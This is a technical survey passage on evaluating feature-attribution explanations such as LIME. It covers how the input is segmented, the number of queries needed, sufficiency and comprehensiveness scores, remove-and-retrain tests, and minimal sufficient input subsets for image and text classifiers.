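A list with one feature is a perfect explanation if the whole shape fits inside one segment, but if the shape extends over eight segments, even a surrogate that includes all eight explains almost nothing. The classifier is equally simple in both cases. Dividing the shape among eight segments turns the classifier's rule into an interaction that a weighted sum can't represent.

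With real networks, how the input is divided seems to matter more than the formula that turns masked predictions into scores. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and scoring on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three image networks. They compared a 7 × 7 grid with about 49 segments from SLIC, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position. To judge each ranking of the pixels, they covered pixels from least to most important, then from most to least important, and measured the difference in how well the prediction was preserved.

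With every pixel in a segment given the same score, LIME's regression averaged 15.0 points on the grid and 17.4 on the SLIC segments. Three other formulas, used in place of the regression, averaged between 14.6 and 15.8 on the grid. Changing the segments therefore improved the average about three times as much as the best change of formula with comparable sampling. The networks tested (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) are old, and the measure evaluates a ranking of the whole image rather than a list of five segments, so the results may differ for current models and short lists.

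In *MOXIE*, Chowdhury and Dubey (2026) used four segmentation methods to divide 50 blood-cell images and 50 photographs of skin lesions into about 100 segments each. They scored the five segments LIME selected by multiplying the share of segments left out by one minus the change in the classifier's confidence. For most of the skin photographs, the prediction stayed the same with almost nothing visible, so they also analyzed the other 12 separately. On those 12, LIME's average score was 0.26 with Voronoi segments, which ignore the content of the image, and 0.50 with watershed segments, which follow its edges.

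All of these lists contained about 5% of the segments, so nearly all of the difference came from how well the five segments preserved the classifier's confidence. The methods may have differed partly because watershed produces segments of very unequal size. In the examples that Chowdhury and Dubey show, watershed explanations had fewer segments but covered more of the picture. Five large segments can cover more of the image than ten small ones, and a score that counts segments favors the five large ones. Twelve images are too few to say which method is best, but they do show that five segments can cover different amounts of an image. A tool that reports k should also report how much of the image those k segments cover.

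### How many queries finer segments need

If large segments are too crude, the user can make them smaller, but LIME then has more weights to estimate, and each masked version requires another run of the classifier. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by the Inception network.

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, calculated a lower limit on the number of queries by treating LIME as a communication problem. The unknown list of k units is the message, and each masked query returns a little information about it. If all lists are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂ C(d, k) bits, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from d. This is 21 bits for 5 of 50 segments, which have about 2.1 million possible lists, and 31 bits for 5 of 200, which have about 2.5 billion.

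How much a query can reveal depends on the classifier's output. If the output were only "yes" or "no", each query would supply at most one bit, and finding the list would take at least 22 queries with 50 segments and 32 with 200. A probability can supply more than one bit, but noise reduces the amount. In Karakaya and Ercetin's model, where the output is a weighted sum plus random noise, a query supplies at most

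½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

bits. If the signal and the noise are equally strong, that is half a bit, which roughly doubles the number of queries. The authors prove that if the list requires more bits per query than the queries can supply, the probability of error approaches 1 as the number of queries grows, no matter which algorithm analyses the results. For a fixed budget of queries, there is therefore a critical resolution beyond which reliable explanation is impossible.

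If k stays fixed, going from 50 to 200 segments adds only ten bits, and LIME's default of 1,000 queries is far above this limit in both cases. But k rarely stays the same when the segments shrink. If every segment is cut into four, an object that covered 5 of 50 segments now covers 20 of 200. Identifying those 20 takes about 90 bits, more than four times as many as before.

The regressions that LIME uses also need more queries than the theoretical minimum. Karakaya and Ercetin simulated a case with 12 units, two of which mattered. A search through all 66 pairs began to find the right one close to the minimum number of queries. Lasso needed more, and ordinary least squares, which estimates all 12 weights before picking the largest two, needed the most. For some numbers of queries, Lasso often picked the wrong pair even though the results contained enough information to identify the right one.

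This matters for images because the software estimates all the weights by default, which takes a number of queries roughly proportional to d. In another test, Karakaya and Ercetin used a photograph of an astronaut and a simulated model that added up the brightness of the face, plus noise. With 300 queries, ridge regression located the face well when there were few segments. It got worse as the number of segments approached 150 and failed almost completely near 300, where there was only one query per segment.

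The simulated model was unusually simple, but Pihlgren and Främling found a similar pattern with real networks. With 49 segments and 50 random queries, LIME's regression scored 6.8 points. It had to estimate 50 numbers (49 weights and a constant) from 50 results, so it could fit the noise perfectly. Two methods that averaged the outputs for each segment scored 16.0 with the same queries. LIME scored 25.8 with 4,000 or 8,000 queries, depending on the network, but it already scored 24.1 with 400, so about eight queries per segment were enough for most of the improvement.

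Ortiz and Boquien (2025), in *Interpreting anomaly detection of SDSS spectra*, faced the same trade-off when they used LIME to find out why a model had flagged certain galaxies as unusual. The model gives an anomaly score rather than a class, and the units were ranges of wavelength in the galaxy's light. With 11 ranges, the weights covered stretches of the spectrum too broad to pick out particular features. With 943, they were mostly noise, and with 111 they were clearer. In a separate test with 77 ranges, 100 queries gave unreliable weights, 1,000 showed the main pattern with some noise, and 5,000 gave a stable result. They judged these results from a few plots, which is weaker evidence than a measured score, but the test suggests that a stable explanation can take considerably more than eight queries per unit.

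More queries don't always solve the problem, because interactions can interfere with the fit, just as noise can. Karakaya and Ercetin removed all noise from their simulation, let pairs of units affect the output jointly, and kept the number of queries below the number of units. Once the joint effects were about as strong as the individual ones, neither Lasso nor ridge regression could reliably find the right list. With enough queries the weights would stabilize, but the five-feature example shows that stable weights can still miss a large part of what the classifier does.

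### When no set of segments is right

Some predictions have a simple explanation that no choice of segments can express. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier labels sepia images "retro" because of their overall tint, which is not located in any particular segment.

LIME's output would depend on how it masks segments. If it replaces each segment with its average colour, the masked photograph is still sepia, the model still predicts "retro", and every weight is close to zero. If it replaces segments with grey, the result depends on how much of the picture must be sepia for the model to predict "retro". Suppose there are 101 segments and more than half must be tinted. This is the majority vote from earlier, and each segment gets a weight of about 0.08. The best five segments explain about 3% of the variance, and all 101 explain about 64%. Which five appear on the list would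 depend on sampling noise, and a user could easily conclude that the model had reacted to the objects in them.

A larger k or a finer division would not fix this. LIME would need "colour tone" as one of its units, masked by turning the whole photograph to neutral colours. With that unit, k = 1 would be enough, but someone would have to suspect, before running LIME, that the tint matters.

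## Testing k features by keeping them and by removing them

A surrogate's weights don't show what the classifier would predict from the k listed units alone, or from everything except them. Finding out takes two more runs of the classifier, one with all the other units masked and one with the k units masked.

### Two scores for one list

Let f(x) be the probability of the predicted class on the full input, f(S) its probability when only the listed units S remain, and f(x without S) its probability when those units alone are missing. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, used these to define two scores that have since become common in research on text:

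sufficiency = f(x) − f(S)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without S)

Both scores measure a drop in probability. A good list has a low sufficiency score, because keeping only the listed units should lower the probability only a little, and a high comprehensiveness score, because removing them should lower it a lot. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower score is better, so some papers reverse its sign to make higher better for both.

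Suppose a classifier gives an input a probability of 0.90, and an explanation method ranks the input's units by importance. Keeping only the top units gives these results:

| Units kept | Probability | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 93% |

Removing the top five units leaves a probability of 0.30. At k = 5, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Removing the five units lowers the probability by two thirds, so they clearly matter, but keeping them alone preserves only 61% of the original probability.

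If the list has to keep 90% of the original probability, it needs to reach 0.81, and the smallest tested k that does so is 10. Nobody tested six to nine units, so six might have been enough, and a different set of units might reach 0.81 with even fewer. If the list only has to preserve the predicted class, five units are enough, because they give that class a probability of 0.55, which no other class can exceed.

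Subtracting one score from the other cancels the original probability:

comprehensiveness − sufficiency = f(S) − f(x without S).

In the example, both sides equal 0.25. The difference between the scores therefore compares the listed features with all the unlisted ones, and it is at most 1.

The two scores can also favour opposite lists. In the earlier five-feature example, the pair {x1, x2} is sufficient but not necessary, so its comprehensiveness score is 0, the worst possible. The pair {x1, x3} is necessary but not sufficient, and its score is 1, the best possible. A low comprehensiveness score is therefore not evidence that a list is insufficient, since it may mean that the input contains another set of features that is also sufficient.

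With real text, the highest-ranked tokens and the remaining tokens can also each be nearly enough to support a prediction. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, tested a film-review classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018. The classifier's average confidence in its original prediction was 85.8% when it saw only the 10% of tokens that an explanation method ranked highest, and 77.7% when it saw only the other 90%.

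### Insertion and deletion curves

Plots of the result against k are usually deletion curves or insertion curves. A deletion curve shows the probability as units are masked one after another, from most to least important, starting with the full input. An insertion curve shows the probability as units are restored in the same order, starting with everything masked. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls early and the area under it is small, while the insertion curve rises early and the area under it is large. For text, DeYoung and colleagues similarly average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

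An area is convenient for comparing rankings, but it can hide how well a list of a given length does. Joining the four points in the example with straight lines gives an insertion curve with an average height of 0.57 between k = 1 and k = 10. Suppose a rival ranking gives 0.05, 0.05, 0.70 and 0.75 at the same points. Its average height is lower, at 0.53, but its top five units preserve more of the prediction (0.70 instead of 0.55). The rival is therefore the better choice for showing users five units.

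### What ERASER measured

ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. DeYoung and colleagues used it to compare LIME with two other ways of ranking tokens. One uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token. The other uses attention weights, which some networks compute when they combine tokens. Their baseline was a random ranking. The table gives the results for LIME and the random ranking on the five datasets where they could use BERT.

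| Dataset | Average tokens per text | Sufficiency: LIME | Sufficiency: random | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Comprehensiveness: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 774 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 327 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 303 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 28 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
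| e-SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 16 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

LIME beat the random ranking on both scores in all five datasets, so the tokens it ranked highest did matter more than others. It is harder to tell whether a few of them were enough, because the good sufficiency scores come from datasets where the lists were long. The five list lengths average 17% of the text, which is about 130 tokens of a film review but fewer than three of an e-SNLI text. On e-SNLI, keeping only the listed tokens lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.39 on average.

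On FEVER, keeping randomly chosen tokens lowered the model's confidence by only 0.12, so a low sufficiency score there is weak evidence that an explanation is good. On MultiRC, LIME's score was negative, meaning the model was more confident with part of the text than with all of it. This can happen because a list of words that favour a class leaves out the words that count against it.

The other two datasets have texts of several thousand tokens, too long for the BERT models, so DeYoung and colleagues used an older kind of network. Removing the tokens that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability by less than 0.03 on both datasets. These networks were poor classifiers, and the authors observe that models which do badly on the task tend to produce poor rankings.

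A method that agreed more with people did not necessarily get a better score on either test. On the film reviews, attention weights matched the passages people marked better than LIME did, but removing the tokens that LIME ranked highest affected the model more.

### Feeding LIME's segments back to the classifier

Shah and Sheppard (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations of Convolutional Neural Network Image Classifications*, ran a keep test on images. They trained Inception-v3 to tell cats from dogs, using 25,000 photographs, and to recognise five kinds of flower, using 734 photographs of each. For every test photograph, they used LIME to find up to n segments that counted in favour of the correct class, hid everything else and gave the result back to the network. They varied n from 1 to 25, and 25 segments covered about half the picture.

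The network classified every cat and dog correctly from the full photographs. With only one segment visible, it still recognised 85% of the cats, and with 25 segments it recognised 95%. It did much worse on dogs when only a few segments were visible, but recognised 90% of them with 25. Shah and Sheppard suggest that dogs need longer explanations because they vary more than cats.

Alternatively, the network may label almost any mostly hidden picture a cat. It would then score well on cats and badly on dogs, whatever the segments contained. Shah and Sheppard call their measure precision, but it is the share of each class's pictures that the network labelled correctly, which rises if the network overuses that class's label. The study did not test blank pictures or randomly chosen segments, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

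The flower results raise the same problem. When few segments were visible, the network did best on daisies, classifying 61% correctly from one segment and 84% from 25, compared with 97% from the full photographs. But it overused the label "daisy" on full photographs, giving it to 39% of them when only a fifth showed daisies. Even with 25 segments, or half the picture, it classified only 29% of dandelions correctly, compared with 67% from the full photographs.

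The network classified roses and sunflowers more accurately from 25 segments than from the full photographs. Shah and Sheppard take this as a sign that LIME filters out noise. However, they asked LIME for segments that favoured the correct class, even when the network had originally chosen another. Hiding the segments that favour the wrong answers would probably correct some mistakes, so the result doesn't show that the segments explain what the network originally predicted.

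In a second experiment, they trained new networks on the explanations alone and tested them on full photographs, to see whether the segments contained the most important information about each class. For cats and dogs, networks trained on one-segment explanations had F-scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 63% and 53%. With five segments, both rose to 90%, close to the 97% that a network reached when trained on the same photographs in full. Yet the original network, which LIME was supposed to explain, often misclassified those five-segment pictures, even though they contained enough information for a new network to learn the difference between cats and dogs.

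### More recent tests on text

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024; final version 2025) uses the keep and remove tests to compare lists of single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of longer phrases. A pair links a token or phrase in one part of the input, such as a claim, with one in another part, such as the evidence for it. Sun et al. gave each kind of list the same number of distinct tokens, because otherwise five pairs of phrases would have an unfair advantage over five words. They measured how often the predicted label stayed the same.

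They compared the lists in twelve settings, combining two datasets, two models and three ways of scoring importance. Single tokens did best on the remove test in seven settings, and pairs of phrases did best on the keep test in seven. Single tokens beat a random selection on both tests. On FEVER, however, both kinds of pair struggled to beat a random selection on the keep test, perhaps because the inputs are longer.

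In a fact-checking example from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a list of single tokens might contain "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but it would not show that the model matched "Rodney" in the claim with "Rodney" in the evidence. The keep test can't detect this omission, because the model can still make the match if both occurrences of "Rodney" are kept, whether or not the reader knows about it.

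The 2024 experiments used BERT and BART, which are small and old by current standards. Good scores for BERT are therefore weak evidence that a few words would be enough for a much larger model. Sun and colleagues left out larger models of the kind behind today's chatbots because of the computing they require. According to Sun's thesis, researchers have recently adapted token-scoring methods to such models, including for answers longer than one token.

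### Is the evidence missing, or is the input strange?

All these tests run the classifier on inputs unlike the ones it learned from, such as five patches of a photograph on a grey background or ten unconnected words from a film review. If the probability drops, the classifier may have lost evidence it needs, or it may handle strange inputs badly. It may also stay confident on a strange input for no good reason, which would make a list of features look sufficient when it isn't.

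Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. ResNet-50, an image network, was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still in the photographs, but the original network couldn't use it.

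The authors conclude that a small subset of the features is enough for the decision, but this supports short explanations less than it might seem to. A tenth of the pixels is still thousands, and because they were scattered at random, they gave a coarse view of the whole scene, whereas an explanation with five segments leaves most of the scene out.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that the usual form of the objection is too weak. For a particular trained model, they point out, replacing the features clearly caused the drop in output. Asking what would have happened if the model had been trained on such inputs is asking about a different model.

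Their own objection is that readers assume an explanation reflects what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike that data, the output depends partly on the model's random initial weights and on technical settings. Suppose someone trains a model to judge the sentiment of single words, then tests it by replacing the word with a mask token. The mask token wasn't in the training data, so the data can't have taught the model what to output for it. Every importance score for this model would depend on that arbitrary output.

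### Retraining on masked data

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It masks the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest in every training and test image, trains a new network on the masked images and measures its accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should drop a lot. Across three collections of photographs, three common gradient-based methods did no better than a random ranking and often did worse. Two methods that combined many noisy copies of the gradients did much better.

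They also tried keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, but this separated the methods poorly. A network can learn so much from a random tenth of the pixels that a good selection has little room to do better. Retraining the classifier therefore makes this a lenient test of whether a list of features is enough.

Retraining also means that the score comes from a different network than the one whose prediction needed explaining. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) is less favourable to ROAR, treating it as more of a measure of which features matter in the dataset.

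The ROAR paper gives an example that supports that view. It uses data with 16 features, only four of which carry any information about the label, and ranks the other 12 as most important, which it considers the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, removing features in this order quickly reduced accuracy, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 were gone. The paper takes this as proof that retraining is necessary.

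But those 12 features were useful to the original model. In the formula for the data, all 16 features share a source of noise that is typically about ten times as strong as the signal. A linear model can use the 12 features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. Removing them harms that model's predictions, even though a new model could be trained to work without them. If the aim is to explain the original model, the 12 features are important, as the test without retraining indicated.

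Redundancy causes a similar problem. If several features carry the same information, a retrained model can switch from one to another, and accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed. In an experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), three explanation methods could each be used to remove 70% of the pixels in small photographs before retrained networks lost any accuracy.

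The same experiment suggests that ROAR favours smooth importance maps. Blurring the map from one method improved its score to about the level of the best methods, although blurring adds no information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. ROAR gives one score for a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the explanation of a particular prediction is good.

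### Training the classifier with masks

Hase and colleagues instead train the classifier from the start on both complete and masked texts. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Users can then test individual explanations on the model that makes the real predictions. Training this way reduced accuracy on complete texts by an average of only 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, and improved accuracy on texts with randomly removed tokens by up to 22.9 points.

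Training models on masked inputs also changed the scores. Hase and colleagues searched for the feature lists with the best sufficiency on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Keeping only the features in the best lists raised confidence by 1.7 points in ordinary BERT models but lowered it by 14.2 points in models trained with masking. At least on this dataset, ordinary training had made short lists look more sufficient than they were for models trained with masking.

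On the four other datasets in the authors' main comparison, sufficiency changed by less than 3 points, but comprehensiveness fell by 13 to 25 points. They think both scores are easier to optimise with ordinary models because it is easier to find a strange fragment that pushes the confidence close to 0 or 1.

The experiment also gives a reason not to judge the k-feature claim by LIME's lists alone. With the same amount of computation, the best of many random lists did better than LIME's list on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A poor score may mean that the method chose the wrong k features, and that a different set of k would have been enough.

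Training with masks requires access to the classifier's training, so an auditor who receives a finished model can't use it. Training a new version brings back the problem that the tested model isn't the one in use. The masked copies of the training examples also keep their original labels even when the remaining words no longer support them, so the model learns to guess from fragments. Hase and colleagues don't claim to have removed the influence of random starting values completely.

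### Choosing a better stand-in

If retraining is impossible, the tester can still choose a way of removing features that disrupts the model less. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens: replacing them with a mask token, blocking the model's attention to them, deleting them from the text, setting their internal representations to zero, and replacing them with words generated by a language model. They removed the same randomly chosen tokens with each method and treated a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the inputs were less unusual for the model.

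The mask token and the attention setting worked best. Setting the representation to zero was up to 10 percentage points worse than the mask token. After training with masks, nearly all the differences disappeared.

Filling the gaps with plausible words often did more than 10 points worse than the best option, although it should produce the most natural texts. This may be a weakness of the comparison, because a plausible word can add evidence for the opposite label. Replacing "dreadful" with "delightful", for example, produces an ordinary review with a different meaning. Accuracy then drops even though the model may be classifying the new text correctly. A mask token adds no new evidence but looks less natural, so testers often have to accept one fault or the other.

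### Raising the scores without a better explanation

Hsia and colleagues showed that a model's builder can get excellent scores without changing the explanations. They added a second model that detects whether an input is a complete text, a list of highlighted tokens, or a text with those tokens removed. The original classifier handles complete texts as usual. The combined system assigns the original prediction a confidence of 1 when the input is a list of highlighted tokens, and 0 when those tokens have been removed.

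The predictions and explanations for complete film reviews stayed the same, but comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 with attention weights as the explanation. With randomly chosen tokens, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored with the unmodified classifier. The trick works because masked texts are easy to recognise. For the three real explanation methods, the second model correctly identified the type of input and the predicted class more than 90% of the time.

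In a narrow sense, the new scores are accurate, since removing the highlighted tokens does change the combined system's output. But that behaviour occurs only during testing and has no effect on the predictions users receive. This is a serious problem if a company gives an auditor both the model and the explanations. An auditor who tests an unaltered model has less reason to worry about this trick.

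Training the tester on masked inputs doesn't solve the problem. Another test, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts and checks whether it can predict the correct label from the explanation alone. For each prediction, Hsia and colleagues listed the words in the text that were most typical of the predicted class in the training data, using no other information about how the classifier had reached its answer. With ten words, the evaluator was 83.7% accurate, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews to pass. With 100 words, it was 92.4% accurate. A list can therefore contain enough evidence for the label without identifying the words that the classifier used.

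## Finding the fewest pixels or words that keep a prediction

Researchers have also searched the input directly for the smallest set of individual words or pixels that keeps the prediction, rather than testing the units LIME selects. The sets they found were often tiny, and in several experiments people could make little sense of them.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, proposed a search for what they call sufficient input subsets. The user picks a threshold, τ, and the method explains only inputs whose score f(x) is at least τ. The score might be the probability of the predicted class. A subset S is sufficient if

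f(x_S) ≥ τ,

where x_S is the input with every feature outside S replaced by its average value in the data.

Trying every subset would take far too long, so the method uses backward selection:

1. Mask each remaining feature in turn to see what happens to the score, then permanently mask the one whose loss hurts the score least. Repeat until no features remain.
2. Start from the fully masked input and restore features in reverse order until the score reaches τ. The restored features are the first subset.
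3. Mask that subset in the original input. If the score is still at least τ, search the remaining features for another subset. Otherwise, stop.

Step 1 continues even after the score falls below τ, because the score can recover. For one handwritten 9, the probability fell below the threshold of 0.7 and later rose back above it. Stopping at the first drop would have produced a much larger subset.

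The method returns nothing if the fully masked input already scores at least τ. It therefore can't explain a default decision, such as a spam filter's "not spam", if the filter gives the same answer when every word is masked.

### The search by hand

Suppose a classifier reads "superb beer, rich malty aroma" and gives a probability of 0.95 that the reviewer liked the aroma. The threshold is 0.80, and all the scores are invented. The first search goes like this:

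| Words still visible | Word to mask next | Score after masking it |
|---|---|---|
| superb, beer, rich, malty, aroma | beer | 0.95 |
| superb, rich, malty, aroma | superb | 0.92 |
| rich, malty, aroma | malty | 0.86 |
| rich, aroma | rich | 0.55 |
| aroma | aroma | 0.30 |

Restoring "aroma" gives 0.55, and adding "rich" gives 0.86, so the first subset is {rich, aroma}. With those two words masked, the other three still score 0.84, so the method searches again. Masking "beer" gives 0.85, and then masking "malty" as well gives 0.83, which leaves "superb" as a sufficient subset by itself. With "rich", "aroma" and "superb" masked, "beer" and "malty" score only 0.35, so the search ends.

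Both subsets are minimal, but only {superb} is the smallest. The first search missed it because "superb" was redundant while the other words were visible. Carter and colleagues prove that removing any one feature from a subset lowers the score below the threshold, but they can't guarantee that no smaller subset exists.

The method can also miss subsets that overlap. In the earlier example of forum posts, {short, new thread} and {short, known author} share a feature, so the method could return at most one of them.

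The first search scored 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 masked texts, and the second scored six. A full search of p features takes p(p + 1)/2 runs of the classifier, which is 5,050 for 100 words and about 525,000 for an image with 1,024 pixels. Running all the candidates for one step as a batch saves time but not computation.

### Small sets in reviews, DNA and digits

Carter and colleagues first applied the method to networks that read beer reviews and predicted the writer's ratings of aroma, appearance and palate on a scale from 0 to 1. They required a prediction of at least 0.85 for positive ratings and at most 0.45 for strongly negative ones. For comparison, they restored words in the order of LIME's scores until the prediction reached the same threshold. The table gives the share of the review that each method needed.

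| Rating | Backward selection: median | Maximum | LIME's order: median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma | 3.9% | 17.3% | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Appearance | 2.6% | 10.6% | 3.7% | 98.2% |
| Palate | 2.4% | 13.7% | 3.0% | 57.0% |

In a review of 150 words, 3.9% is about six words. Most reviews had only one or two such sets for aroma. LIME's order was typically not much worse, but for some reviews it needed more than half the text when a few words would have been enough.

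Many of these sets are easy to understand. Sets for a good aroma included "smell amazing wonderful" and "creme brulee brulee", and one for a bad aroma was just "awful". But the network often relied on text other than the sentences people marked as describing the aroma. In one review, keeping only the marked sentences lowered the predicted rating from 0.93 to 0.62.

The method also found meaningful sets of bases in DNA. Carter and colleagues used 422 networks, each of which predicted whether a particular protein would bind to a sequence of 101 bases. They set each threshold so that only the top 10% of predictions passed. The method usually found one set per sequence, and the sets matched known binding patterns more closely than those from the other methods they tried. The search does not favour neighbouring bases, but the sets they examined still formed short, recognisable sequences.

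Results on handwritten digits were less reassuring. Of two networks with similar accuracy (99.1% and 98.3%), one needed a few connected strokes to predict "4", while the other needed pixels from all over the digit. A set of pixels that was sufficient for one network was usually not sufficient for the other.

### Confident predictions from 5% of the pixels

On colour photographs, the same search produced sets of pixels that people couldn't make sense of. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied it to CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as ships, birds and frogs. They define overinterpretation as finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

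They tested three kinds of convolutional network with a threshold of 0.99, on images that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence. The average set contained 22 to 26 pixels, or 2.2% to 2.5% of the image. They then kept the best 5% of the pixels in every test image, about 51 pixels, and masked the rest.

| Network | Average set at 0.99 | Accuracy: full images | Accuracy: best 5% of pixels | Accuracy: random 5% |
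|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 2.4% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 2.5% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 2.2% | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The networks were slightly more confident in their original predictions with 95% of the image masked than with all of it visible. The search selects pixels that preserve the original prediction, correct or not, so the matching accuracy is less surprising than it looks, though it is surprising that 51 pixels are nearly always enough.

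Four people tried to classify 100 of these images that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. With 5% of the pixels visible, they were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Carter and colleagues think colour helped them a little, since blue sky suggests an airplane, a ship or a bird. Accuracy rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half of them. People get about 94% of the full images right. Four participants is a small sample, but the gap between 19% and 94% is too large for that to matter much.

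For these networks, a few features can be enough to preserve a prediction without helping a person understand it. A smaller set also isn't necessarily a better explanation. The sets were consistently smaller for misclassified images, even though the networks were less confident about those images and lower confidence normally makes the sets larger. A very small set may therefore indicate that the prediction is wrong.

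One limitation of the experiment is that a single pixel can't be interpreted on its own. The experiment shows that the smallest sets of pixels can be unreadable, but a set of five whole segments might still show a recognisable part of the object.

### Larger photographs

Photographs from ImageNet are too large for the original search. Inception v3 processes each one at 89,401 pixels, so finding one set would take about four billion runs of the network. Carter and colleagues replaced the trial masking with a gradient, which estimates in one pass how much the prediction would change if each pixel were masked. They also masked 100 pixels per step instead of one. Each search then took about 900 gradient calculations, and a batch of 32 images took one or two minutes. The sets still pass the threshold, but they may be larger than those from the full search.

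With a threshold of 0.9, Inception v3 needed 9.1% of the image on average. That is a small share of the image but still about 8,200 pixels, which is a long list of features. The class averages ranged from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40.0% for English foxhounds.

Many of the pixels were near the edge of the photograph or outside the object. The set of pixels for a pizza followed the plate and the table, and the set for a traffic light consisted of sky. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

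However, the location of the pixels depends partly on the search. The gradient version also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, although the full search had found other sets for the same networks. In the full search, many of ResNet20's pixels were along the bottom edge because of how the program broke ties, and they moved towards the centre when it broke ties at random. The pizza result shows that the plate and table are enough for the network to predict "pizza", but the network may still use the pizza when both are visible.

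### Deleting words until almost none are left

Feng, Wallace and colleagues had already found something similar for text in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018). Their method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word that seems least important and stops before the prediction changes. They also explored several deletion orders at once to find even shorter texts.

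They tested it on three tasks. In SQuAD, a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. In SNLI, it predicts whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They could reduce the SQuAD questions to an average of 2.3 words, the second sentence in SNLI to 1.5 and the VQA questions to 2.3.

One SQuAD question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" With the question reduced to the single word "did", the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

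Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers 200 examples from each task. The models had answered all of them correctly before and after the deletions.

| Task | People's score: full text | People's score: reduced text |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The SQuAD scores measure overlap with the correct answer, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. When workers chose between a reduced text and one with the same number of randomly chosen words, they picked each about half the time on most of the tasks.

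Feng and colleagues shortened only the question or the second sentence, and the model still received the whole paragraph, first sentence or image. So these results don't quite mean that one or two words were enough for a prediction. "Did" was enough only alongside a paragraph in which "Colorado Springs experiments" was a fairly likely answer to any question.

Even so, the results cast doubt on lists of important words. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" had the lowest importance score. Without that word, a reader couldn't tell which of the two teams the question was about, yet the model gave the same answer with about the same confidence. Deleting words also changed the importance scores of the remaining words a lot. In another question, deleting one word moved "advertisement" from most important to least important.

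### Are the patterns real?

Unreadable sets may contain real statistical patterns that occur throughout the dataset but mean nothing to people. They may instead be artefacts of masking. A photograph with 51 visible pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and there are more than 10^86 ways to choose those pixels, so a search might find a combination that produces a confident output by chance.

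Carter and colleagues argue that the 5% images contain real patterns. They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on 5% versions of the test images. The new networks were almost as accurate as networks trained on full images, even when a different kind of network had chosen the pixels.

| Source of the images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
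| 5% chosen by ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 5% chosen by ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| 5% chosen by VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

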